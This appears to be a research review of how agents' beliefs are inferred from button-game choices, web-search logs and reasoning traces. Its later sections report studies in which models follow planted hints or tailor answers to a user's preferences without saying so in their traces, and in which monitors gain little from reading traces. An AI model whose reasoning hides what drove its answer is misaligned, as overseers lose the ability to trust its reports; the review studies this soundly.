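The longer trace reaches the same answer as Bayes' rule, but it suggests that the model used a shortcut, picking the button with the highest share of reds regardless of how many times each had been pressed. If one button had been red on its only press and another on nine presses out of ten, this shortcut would favour the first, while Bayes' rule would favour the second by about 22 to 1. A low inference loss therefore shows that a model's answers are close to the best available, but not whether the model calculates anything like a posterior.

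### A description with a few adjustable numbers

To characterise how players depart from the ideal, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a mathematical description to each one's presses and answers. For a player with perfect memory, the probability of finally choosing button $i$ is proportional to

$$\omega_i \times p_i^{\kappa}$$

where $p_i$ is the posterior, $\omega_i$ is a fixed preference for that letter and $\kappa$ is the final-choice sharpness. With no letter preference and $\kappa = 1$, the player in the worked example names A 60% of the time, matching the posterior. As $\kappa$ grows, the player names the most probable button almost every time. GPT-5 had a sharpness of 0.67 at low effort and 2.06 at high effort. In the worked example, these values would make it name A about 49% and 85% of the time, leaving aside its letter preferences. For people as a group, the figure was 1.71.

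The memory parameter, $\beta$, controls how much weight older and newer results get. At zero, they all count equally. A positive value multiplies a result's weight by $e^{-\beta}$ for each round that passes, so the player gradually forgets. With a negative value, each new result counts for less than the one before. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, $\beta$ was −2.34, which gives each result about a tenth of the weight of the previous one. This fits the short trace, where the model mentioned only the first two rounds. At high effort, $\beta$ was −0.05, close to equal weighting. For people, it was 0.08, a small effect per round that compounds, so by the end of a 15-round game the first result has about a third of the weight of the last.

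Sampling gain is the counterpart of sharpness for presses. Its effect grows over a game, so presses become less exploratory and follow the evidence more closely. Sampling gain was 1.74 for people and 0.63 for GPT-5 at high effort. If A is hidden in the last round of a four-round game, after the three presses in the worked example, these values make a person about 16 times as likely to press C as B, and GPT-5 less than 3 times as likely, ignoring other habits.

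Inertia is an extra tendency to press the last button again. It multiplied GPT-5's odds of a repeat by about 4.3 at low effort but by only 1.05 at high effort. Letter preferences remained stronger at high effort. With no evidence, GPT-5 mini would press A about 26 times as often as D at low effort, and still nearly 3 times as often at high effort.

This description predicted new games better than a baseline for all 38 players, including people as a group and the optimal player. The baseline was undemanding because it used only how often each player picked each option. The researchers also simulated games from the fitted numbers, and the simulated losses correlated with the real ones at 0.95 for inference and 0.75 for sampling. When they refitted the description to simulated games, where they knew the true numbers, they generally got those numbers back.

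Memory, the relative weight a player gives to old and new results, was the hardest parameter to estimate reliably. If a player's choices barely depend on the evidence, this weighting hardly affects them, and many values of $\beta$ fit equally well. Centaur, a family of models trained on human choices from psychology experiments, scored near chance on this task. Its smaller version had a memory value of 0.60, which would normally indicate rapid forgetting, but its final-choice sharpness was 0.006, so its final answers contain almost no information about its memory.

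Recovering known numbers from simulated players also can't show that real players follow the equations. The optimal player is a useful test because its rule is known exactly. It always presses the available button with the highest posterior and has no tendency to repeat itself. The fit still gave it an inertia of 0.65, which nearly doubles the odds of a repeat and is higher than GPT-5 mini's inertia at either level of effort. A likely reason is that the equations make early presses close to random, so when an optimal player sensibly presses the same button again after a red outcome, the fit counts the repeat as inertia. Inertia in a language model could have the same origin, so the fitted value alone doesn't establish that the model was repeating itself for no reason.

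### Looking for the same pattern inside gpt-oss-20b

To compare the fitted description with gpt-oss-20b's activations, Guiomar and colleagues recorded 50 games at each level of effort and averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the reasoning before each choice. Linear probes predicted the chosen button with an $R^2$ above 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction.

The simplest explanation is that the probes detected the letter the model had just written. The last few tokens of a trace often state the choice, as both printed traces do, and the probes worked best in the early-to-middle layers, where information about the words themselves is easy to find. In a control test, probes trained at one level of effort failed almost completely at the other, which wouldn't happen if a letter left exactly the same pattern at both levels. But the short and long traces also end in different styles,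 so the control doesn't rule out this explanation. A stronger test would use activations from before the model first mentioned a letter.

To follow the evidence through a game, the researchers averaged the activations for each button and measured which average the model's activations were closest to in each round. In one example game, the posterior moved from C to A around round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away from C in round 12, passed close to B, and settled near A from round 14, while at low effort they stayed near C throughout. Both paths match the fitted description's predictions, including the persistence of earlier evidence at low effort.

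One game can't show how often the match occurs. Being close to the average for A may also just mean that the model was about to name A, which its answer would reveal anyway. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

### From buttons to open-ended search

Some of these methods would work on the parcel agent. A researcher could disable the carrier's status tool and watch what the agent does next. If its choices depend on what could affect the journey, it has a reason to check the forecast, whereas if it keeps calling the disabled tool, it may be repeating itself. Listing the tools in a different order would expose a preference for whichever comes first, just as hiding A exposes a preference for early letters. A researcher could also give the evidence that one agent collected to a different model and see whether it reaches a better answer. This would roughly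 separate gathering evidence from using it, although the second model can also misread the evidence and so can't set the upper limit that Bayes' rule provides.

The exact calculations from the button game can't be repeated for an agent tracking a parcel. The game has four known hypotheses and a known probability of red under each, but nobody knows how likely a carrier's website would be to show "left Glasgow at six" if the parcel were going to be late. There is therefore no agreed posterior to compare the agent's searches with. The agent also writes its own search queries, so a researcher has no fixed set of options to list and hide one at a time.

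Inferring an agent's beliefs from its searches is also less reliable. In this game, a press of A suggests that the player favours A, but only because pressing the favourite happens to be the best policy. In other tasks, the most useful thing to check may be something the agent considers unlikely. An agent that is 90% sure the parcel will arrive might look up road closures because nothing else could change its answer. An observer who assumed that agents search for what they expect would conclude that it was pessimistic.

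The button game also fixes the number of presses in advance, so it cannot show when a model would decide it has enough evidence. An agent in an open-ended search makes that decision after every result. To learn whether ten status checks reflect doubt or bad planning, a developer would need a task in which the player can choose when to stop.

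## What logs of web searches show and leave out

Researchers can collect logs of open-ended web searches in very large numbers and look for patterns in when agents search, how they change their queries and when they stop, but these searches don't allow the exact calculations that the button game does.

### Three collections of searches

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for AI research, between June and December 2025. Each log entry gives the query, the time, an anonymised client address and the number of documents requested. The log doesn't identify the agents or include their reasoning or answers. It also doesn't mark where one task ends and the next begins, so the researchers trained a classifier to judge whether two queries belonged together. A query started a new session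 if it matched no active session from the same address, or if more than ten minutes had passed. This method produced 3.97 million sessions.

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, ran the search agents themselves, so they knew where each task began and ended. They used about 205,000 questions from three public collections and recorded the agents' queries, search results, written reasoning and answers. The agents were two versions of Search-R1, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and AutoRefine, with 3 billion, all far smaller than the leading commercial models.

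*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers recruited 613 people, who used their rights under European data protection law to obtain their chat histories and donated 171,264 conversations. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its API.

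### When agents search

The DeepResearchGym log contains only searches, so it can't show how often an agent decided not to search, but the donated conversations can. In those conversations, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in under 3%, but their users were asking different things.

When four models were given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. Amani and colleagues took the prompts from ChatGPT conversations and chose them so that half had originally led to a search. ChatGPT had therefore searched for 500 of the prompts, while GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 through the API, although both are OpenAI products. Whether a search happens therefore depends on the model and the program around it as well as on the question.

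### How agents change their queries

Ning and colleagues had GPT-5 nano sort each pair of consecutive queries into one of four types. The examples below show what could follow the query "Glasgow snow closures". Overlap is the number of documents that both queries return, divided by the number that either returns.

| Change | Example of the next query | Share of changes | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|---|
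| Narrower | "Glasgow motorway snow closures Thursday" | 22% | 23% |
| Broader | "snow closures" | 9% | 23% |
| Different angle | "Glasgow parcel depots in snow" | 37% | 7% |
| Near-repeat | "snow closures in Glasgow" | 32% | 78% |

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with 95% of the labels in a sample of 2,000 pairs. Near-repeats made up 34% of changes in fact-finding sessions, compared with 18% in sessions that called for analysis. In the fact-finding sessions, their share rose to 43% by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues suggest that agents looking for facts get stuck in loops when the results don't help.

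Some of this repetition may come from how Ning and colleagues built the sessions. Their classifier joins queries that look related, so an agent that repeated itself would stay in the same session, while one that switched to a very different query could appear to have started a new one. The requests also came from only 558 client addresses, an average of about 26,000 each. A researcher training or testing an agent may run many copies on the same question at once, and their nearly identical queries could end up in one session. Ning and colleagues removed extreme bursts of repetition, but smaller ones would be hard to tell from a single agent repeating itself.

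Pezzuti and colleagues labelled most changes by comparing the words directly, without using a model. They recorded whether each query added words to the previous one, removed words from it, repeated it exactly, repeated an older query exactly, or changed in some other way. For each type of change, they calculated how often the run ended immediately afterwards. If an agent repeats its previous query 200 times across many runs, and 50 of those repeats are the last search in their run, the probability of stopping after a repeat is 25%.

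The agents added or removed query words mainly in their first few searches. Later they tended to alternate between a substantially different query and an exact copy of an older one, perhaps returning to the older query when the new one failed. Human searchers more often submitted the same query twice in a row, according to figures Pezzuti and colleagues took from Pass, Chowdhury and Torgeson's *A Picture of Search* (2006). That comparison is weak, though, because a human "repeat" in those figures means a click for more results.

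It is also hard to tell from either dataset why an agent stopped searching. About 48% of Ning and colleagues' sessions contain a single query, and 90% of the longer ones have ten or fewer, but a session ends whenever no related query arrives within ten minutes. The agent might have answered, crashed or spent a long time on something else. Pezzuti and colleagues' runs can also end in an error. With one search system, AutoRefine produced answers to only about 5,200 of 7,405 questions, so the last search in a run often wasn't followed by any decision.

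### Tracing new words to earlier results

If an agent reads its search results, some of their words should turn up in its next query. Ning and colleagues measure this with what they call the context-driven term adoption rate. They take the words of the new query that were not in the previous one, leave out common words such as "the", and count how many appear in the documents already returned:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{new words that appear in earlier results}}{\text{all new words}}$$

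They calculate it once using only the latest results and once using all the results so far. Suppose the parcel agent makes three searches.

| Query | New words | Relevant words in its results |
|---|---|---|
| parcel delays Glasgow Leeds | – | M74, snow, closed, Beattock |
| M74 snow closure Glasgow | M74, snow, closure | reopening |
| M74 Beattock reopening forecast | Beattock, reopening, forecast | – |

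For the second query, the rate is 2/3 because the first results contained "M74" and "snow" but not "closure". They did contain "closed", but the measure counts only exact matches. For the third query, the rate is 1/3 using only the latest results, which contain just "reopening" of its three terms. Using all results, it is 2/3, because the first results also contained "Beattock".

Across the real sessions, the average score was 49% using the latest results and 54% using all of them. It was 78% for queries that became narrower and 21% for near-repeats. Ning and colleagues take the 21% as a sign that agents in loops make little use of what they found. However, their formula gives zero to any query with no new words, so an exact repeat scores zero even if the agent read every document carefully. Without the near-repeats, the overall average would be about 70%.

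A high rate doesn't show that the agent took its words from the results either. The M74 is the main motorway south from Glasgow, so "M74" could have come from the model's training, and "snow" could have come from the forecast tool or the user. Long documents also contain so many words that some matches will be accidental. A useful baseline would be the rate for documents on the same subject that the agent never received.

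The formula also ignores timing. More than half of consecutive requests in the sessions came within ten seconds of each other, and some agents send several queries at once. If the parcel agent sent its first two queries together, the results of the first could not have influenced the second, but the formula would still give 2/3.

Amani and colleagues tried to trace words to more sources, including the latest prompt, the conversation so far and earlier results. In the first round of searches, most of the words came from the conversation, and search results contributed more in later rounds. The researchers attribute a small but growing share of the words to the model's own knowledge, but acknowledge that they can't separate it cleanly from the other sources.

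A better experiment would replace "M74" in the first results with the name of an invented road. If the next query contains that name, the agent must have taken it from the results, because it could not have learned it anywhere else.

### Searches as a path

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked at where searches go rather than which words they contain. They took 7,323 school arithmetic problems, separated each question from its facts, and hid the facts among 32,315 short documents. To work out how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, for example, the agent has to find the price of the apples, the size of each order and any discounts.

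To turn a run into a path, the researchers convert every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm sorts these lists into 250 clusters of similar documents, such as grocery receipts or sports statistics. The researchers convert each query in the same way and assign it to the cluster with the closest centre. If the agent asks for the next page of results, it stays in the same cluster.

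A step is exploration if the agent enters a cluster for the first time, exploitation if it stays in the same cluster, and a revisit if it returns to one it had left. A path through clusters A, B, A, A, C consists of exploration, exploration, revisit, exploitation and exploration, so its revisit ratio is one in five.

Returning to a cluster of documents can help an agent find something it missed. In the task about Kelly's and Becky's apples, OpenAI's o3 searched for a "ledger" in a cluster of financial records and missed the document it needed. Two searches later, it returned to that cluster with a simpler query and found Becky's discount. But a revisit doesn't always mean that an agent is reconsidering something. The price labels for Kelly's and Becky's apples are in the same cluster, so an agent that looks up one label and checks a discount elsewhere has to return to that cluster to see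 the other label for the first time.

Across models, the revisit ratio rose with accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 never revisited a cluster and answered 19% of questions correctly, while o3 had a revisit ratio of 25% and answered 68% correctly. The number of calls partly explains this, because a revisit needs at least three calls, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one while o3 averaged 13.

If revisits caused the better answers, making a model revisit more should help. In one test, the researchers told models to continue whenever they tried to stop. In others, the researchers gave models an extra tool for returning to earlier searches, or one that only made them write out their thinking.

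| Model and condition | Tool calls | Revisit ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, usual | 5.4 | 12% | 37% |
| Kimi K2, told to continue | 24.8 | 32% | 40% |
| Kimi K2, revisit tool | 7.0 | 15% | 46% |
| Kimi K2, thinking tool | 5.2 | 11% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Scout, usual | 2.1 | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout, told to continue | 21.5 | 35% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, usual | 2.1 | 3% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, told to continue | 6.2 | 7% | 13% |

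Zhu and colleagues conclude that revisiting is an important skill and that encouraging it works better than demanding more searches. But the thinking tool helped Kimi K2 as much as the revisit tool did, without raising its revisit ratio. When the three models were told to continue, one hardly improved, one doubled its accuracy and one got worse. The revisit ratio is a reasonable guide to which models will do well on this task, but the evidence that revisits themselves produce the right answers is much weaker.

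### From a returned document to a changed answer

People often say that an agent "relied on" a document in its log, such as a news page about a road closure that the parcel agent's search might return. This can mean several things, and the log supports only some of them.

| Claim | In the parcel example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested it | It searched for closures, or asked for the page by its address | The tool call in the log |
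| The tool returned it | The news page was among the results | The result in the log |
| The agent used it | The page affected a later query, the reasoning or the answer | Repeated runs with the page removed or altered |
| It changed the answer | The agent would have answered differently without it | A comparison of the final answers in those runs |

A complete log settles the first two claims, but many logs are incomplete. DeepResearchGym did not store the documents it returned, so Ning and colleagues resent the queries to find out what the agents would have received. This works because DeepResearchGym searches a fixed copy of the web. It would fail on the live web, where the news page might have changed since the original search. The program running the agent can also shorten a document before the model reads it. Pezzuti and colleagues cut each document to 512 tokens, so a model would not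 see a closure mentioned after that point.

To test whether the agent used the page, a researcher can delete it from the search results and restart the agent from just after that search. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the runs with an equal number in which the page stays. If the agent searches for reopening times in 80 of 100 runs with the page and in 10 of 100 without it, the page affected what the agent searched for next. The page may still not have changed the answer, because the agent could find that the road will reopen by morning and answer "yes" as often as it does without the page.

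Removing one page at a time can also miss evidence that mattered. If two news pages report the same closure, the agent's answer may stay the same when either page is removed but change when both are. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training affects search, also distinguishes between whether the answer changes with the evidence and whether the evidence causally influences the decisions along the way. Altering a page tests the first directly, but a researcher has to follow the intermediate steps too to test the second.

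Amani and colleagues ran a cruder version of the removal test. They reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average score for factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most, and its score fell slightly with search, from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete. Because switching off search removes every result at once, the test can't show which document made the difference. On a sample of 30 answers, the rating model came within one point of the typical human rating only 67% to 77% of the time, so small differences should be treated with some caution.

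Citations also don't establish which search results a model used. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in an answer, depending on the platform and setting, had support in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The model may have used those pages without crediting them, or it may have known the facts already. Finding the relevant documents doesn't ensure a correct answer, either. In GSM-Agent, when Zhu and colleagues told Kimi K2 to continue, the share of tasks in which it found every relevant document rose from 24% to 44%, but its accuracy rose by less than 3 points. In at least 4% of tasks, it found every relevant document and still didn't get credit for a correct answer. It may have reasoned badly, broken the required answer format or run into the limit on searches, but the figures don't show which.

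When a person clicks on a title that looks useful, a search engine can record the click and how long the person stays on the page. An agent usually leaves no such record, because its search tool returns the text of several documents at once and the model processes them all without choosing one to open. A developer could record a similar choice by having the tool return only titles and require a separate call to open each page, much as Mouselab covers the cells of a table. The log would then show which pages the agent opened, but not whether their contents affected its decision, and the change might alter how the agent searches.

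### Repeated searches and doubt

Someone who checks the carrier's status ten times may be in doubt, and checking again can be sensible because the status may change during the day. Repeating an exact search on a fixed copy of the web is not useful, however uncertain the searcher is, because it returns the same documents.

How often a model searches can depend more on which model it is than on how certain it is. With the same search system and the same 7,405 questions, Pezzuti and colleagues' larger version of Search-R1 made about 21,700 searches. The smaller one made only 284, although it probably knew fewer of the answers and so had more reason to search. StepSearch, a training method that Huang and colleagues describe, rewards searches that gain information and penalises redundant ones, so a model trained with it should repeat fewer searches however unsure it is.

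Instructions in the prompt also affect how models use tools. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to make at least 50 tool calls. Claude models tested their ideas more, while Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number. Logs often omit the prompt, and without it a reader could mistake those empty calls for doubt. Amani and colleagues measured the effect on web search by giving OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. o4-mini then searched for 478 of the 1,000 prompts instead of 634, which was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

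Poor results are another likely cause of extra searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines searches that can't improve the answer, such as those for unanswerable questions. These were most common in reasoning models, in long conversations and when the search tool returned irrelevant material. Search also made the models worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions, so the extra searching didn't come with more willingness to admit doubt.

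Pezzuti and colleagues' totals show that the larger Search-R1 made 15% fewer searches on one set of questions and 22% fewer on another when a second program put the best documents first. The pattern of reformulations stayed almost the same, but the drop in searches contradicts their report that better search results didn't alter their agents' behaviour.

Models can also make extra calls when the results are reliable. *ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gave models logic puzzles with some clues missing and a tool that always answers questions about the solution correctly. The value of a question is how far it reduces the number of possible solutions. If the answer cuts eight possibilities to two, the gain is $\log_2 8 - \log_2 2 = 2$ bits, and asking the same question again gains nothing. GPT-5 solved about 99% of medium-difficulty puzzles but made 70% to 270% more calls than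 the theoretical minimum. Not all of the extra calls were wasteful, since a model that doesn't know which clue is missing would need luck to ask the ideal questions every time. The puzzles still let researchers separate calls that narrowed the possibilities from calls that could not have helped.

### Early stopping and confidence

An agent may stop searching early because it is confident, because it has given up, or because it has reached a limit. Zhu and colleagues capped their agents at 50 rounds of searching, and a run that ends at such a cap gives no evidence of what the model believed. Developers also fix other settings in advance. The number of documents requested changed from one search to the next in only 1.35% of Ning and colleagues' sessions, so an unchanging number is poor evidence that the agent was satisfied with it.

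*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, some on well-known facts and others on news from after their training, and let them decline to answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead. A log of searches alone would leave out those declined questions and make Mistral Small look more confident than the other two.

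Even the two selective models were responding partly to wording. When the news questions did not explicitly mention a time, their score for searching when they should fell from about 0.72 to 0.57–0.58. The models had equally little information about the news in both cases, so part of their apparent ability to detect gaps in that information was a reaction to the mention of a time.

To test whether the parcel agent searches more when it is unsure, a developer would have to vary only the evidence and keep the model, prompt, call limit and search system the same. The carrier's status could strongly suggest an on-time delivery in some runs and fit either outcome in others. More searches after the ambiguous status would support the idea that the agent searches more when unsure, provided the developer had tried several wordings and avoided words such as "unclear" that might trigger a search by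 themselves.

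## Whether traces name the evidence that changed the answer

Suppose a news page about a road closure changes the parcel agent's answer from "yes" to "no". A developer could discover this by rerunning the agent many times without the page, but reading the trace and finding the page given as the reason would take much less work. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people's explanations of their own choices can be trusted in this way.

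### What people can report about their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings on display in a shop and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice using general ideas about what makes a product good, not memory of what caused the choice. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

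Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can reliably say what they are attending to at the time, for instance by thinking aloud as they solve a puzzle. Their reports get worse when they answer later, or when the question is about a cause they never noticed. The shoppers presumably had no thoughts about position to report.

A reasoning trace is closer to thinking aloud, since the model writes it before answering, while asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer is closer to interviewing the shoppers. But a model can use parts of its prompt without mentioning them in the trace, so the psychology research isn't enough to determine how reliable traces are.

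### The hint test

In the usual experiment, the researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the cue probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which had no special training in reasoning. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes one version in which the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always A. This pattern biased the models' answers, but the models wrote plausible explanations that did not mention it.

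Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude mentioned this hint more often than hints in general, so its omissions don't look like a policy of concealing misconduct.

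Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its reasoning would disclose more of it. The mention rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints over 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that harder tasks might require models to write more of their real reasoning in the trace.

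### Allowing for coincidence

Some answers would have switched to D even without the cue, because a model's output is partly random. In those cases the cue didn't cause the switch, so its absence from the trace isn't an omission.

Suppose 250 answers switch to the option the cue favours, and 100 of their traces mention the cue. The raw mention rate is 100/250, or 40%. Now suppose the researcher reruns the questions without the cue and finds that about 50 of the answers would have switched anyway. Only 200 answers were due to the cue, so the corrected rate is

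$$\frac{100}{250 - 50} = 50\%$$

This assumes that every mention comes from an answer the cue changed. If all 50 coincidental answers also mentioned the cue, then only 50 of the 200 cue-driven answers did, and the rate is 25%. Based on the totals alone, the rate could be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

To narrow this range, the researcher has to judge each answer separately. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked each question four more times without the cue. They counted the cue as influential if the model had given the cued answer and at most one of the four reruns matched it. They counted it as not influential if three or four matched, and left the case out if exactly two did.

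Randomness also affects a method that works perfectly in theory. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proposes removing any hint that the explanation doesn't credit and having the model answer again. Any answer that still follows the hint must then credit it, so the mention rate is 100%. But the proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Otherwise, some of the new answers would match the hint by chance without mentioning it.

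### Four results for one model

Other studies found much higher mention rates for DeepSeek R1 than Anthropic did. Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young (2026) reported 75% in *Lie to Me*.

| Study | Hints | R1's mention rate when its answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several kinds, some right and some wrong | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Cues such as a professor's opinion | 59% |
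| Young | Six kinds, all wrong and worded more explicitly | 75% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A "dev note" giving a wrong answer | 97% (30 of 31) |

Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to R1 and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Using only wrong hints may also have raised the acknowledgment rate, because the model can comment on the conflict between a wrong hint and its own working.

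Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions. The answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and the share of these runs in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

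These figures are based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords first and used other models only if it found none. On the same runs, the first method gave an overall rate of 70% and the second gave 83%. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 54% and 97%. In its trace, a model can mention the professor, say it will check for itself, and then argue for the professor's answer. The keyword method would count this as disclosure, but a stricter judge might not.

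A single trace may also omit something that another trace from the same model would mention. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces from the small model gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for two other models. They conclude that many omissions reflect incomplete traces, not false ones. That may be right, but it wouldn't help someone who reads only one trace. Even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time.

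All these tests use planted hints, so they don't show whether traces are misleading in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin and colleagues, used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and wrote a reasonable-looking argument each time. An early version of the paper, from 2025, reported that 16.3% of pairs were unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for R1.

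### Cues that arrive through tools

Hint tests usually put the cue in the user's message, but an agent also gets information from emails, documents and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, built FACE-Eval to test whether the cue's location affects chain-of-thought faithfulness. It has 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's preferences and 100 without one. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. Other scenarios concern ethics, equality, trust in authority and expertise.

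The researchers varied whether the cue appeared in the user's message or in a tool result, and whether it was a direct summary of the preference or raw material that implied it, such as emails or browsing history. The wording was identical in both locations. For the tool results, the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from there. The models never chose to look anything up, so the test can't show what they would write about evidence they had decided to seek.

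Gema and colleagues checked whether the trace records a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentions the cue. Suppose 50 of 100 answers match the preference, and 30 of those 50 have traces that record such a decision. The verbalized commitment rate is 30/50, or 60%. The unverbalized adoption rate is the share of all 100 answers that match the preference without recording the decision, or 20% here.

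The study covered 15 open models from eight families, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. All 15 recorded the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than in a tool result, and more often when it was direct than implied. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also adopted the cue without verbalizing it more often when it was in a tool result, by 3 to 21 points. Unverbalized adoption was also more common for implied cues than direct ones in 28 of 30 comparisons.

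Difficulty understanding the implied cues doesn't seem to fully explain their lower commitment rate. In a separate test, eleven of the models identified the preference from the cue alone, and each was right more than 80% of the time. When the models rated direct and implied cues as equally clear, the commitment rate was still about 13 or 14 points higher for direct cues.

It is harder to rule out that answers matched the cue by coincidence. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but when it took one with the cue present, it might have sided with the user for other reasons. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always picked a side would match the user's preference half the time. The actual match rates, averaged over the models, were between 43% and 58%. Some answers may have fitted neither side,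 which would make coincidental matches rarer, but the averages alone don't show that the cues changed many answers.

This could explain part of the difference between user messages and tool results. Suppose 40 of 100 answers would match the preference without the cue. A cue in the user's message changes 20 more, and all 20 of those traces record the decision, so the commitment rate is 20/60, or 33%. If the same cue in a tool result changes nothing, the commitment rate is 0/40, even though no trace omits an influence on the answer. Unverbalized adoption is 40% in both cases, so the difference the researchers found in that measure is somewhat better evidence. Rerunning each prompt several times without the cue, as Zhou and colleagues did, would help show how many answers the cue changed.

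Gema and colleagues also tried instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. They compared how often models adopted cues without saying so when the cues came from tool results and when they came from user messages. With the instruction, the gap between these two rates shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models mentioned cues in user messages less often. Warning the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

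The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna look for tailored answers among the answers from the largest model in each family. Accuracy here is the chance that the monitor gives a tailored answer a higher suspicion score than an untailored one, so guessing gives 50%. Luna scored between 71% and 73% when it saw the conversation, the answer and the trace. The trace added only 1 to 2 points for cues in user messages and had no detectable benefit for cues in tool results. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the trace in all four conditions.

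### Hints that change the reasoning but not the answer

A hint that matches the answer a model would give anyway can't change that answer, so the usual test excludes it. Cornish and Rogers included such hints by analysing every response R1 gave to 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects in a row. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint. The strong hint was a line added to the prompt, labelled as a developer's note, saying that the correct answer was A.

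R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 puzzles where A was wrong, but in only 2 of the 146 where A was right. R1 could solve these puzzles without help and may not have needed the note, so the second result doesn't by itself show that R1 failed to disclose using it.

However, R1 also checked its work less when the note was right. Without a hint, 62.3% of its traces for puzzles with the answer A included some rechecking, such as looking for another arrangement that fitted the clues. This fell to 45.2% when the note confirmed the answer. Without a hint, R1 rechecked about equally often for the other letters, so a preference for stopping at A wouldn't explain the drop. The note apparently made R1 less likely to check, although almost none of the traces mentioned it. When the note was wrong, R1 rechecked 99.7% of the time.

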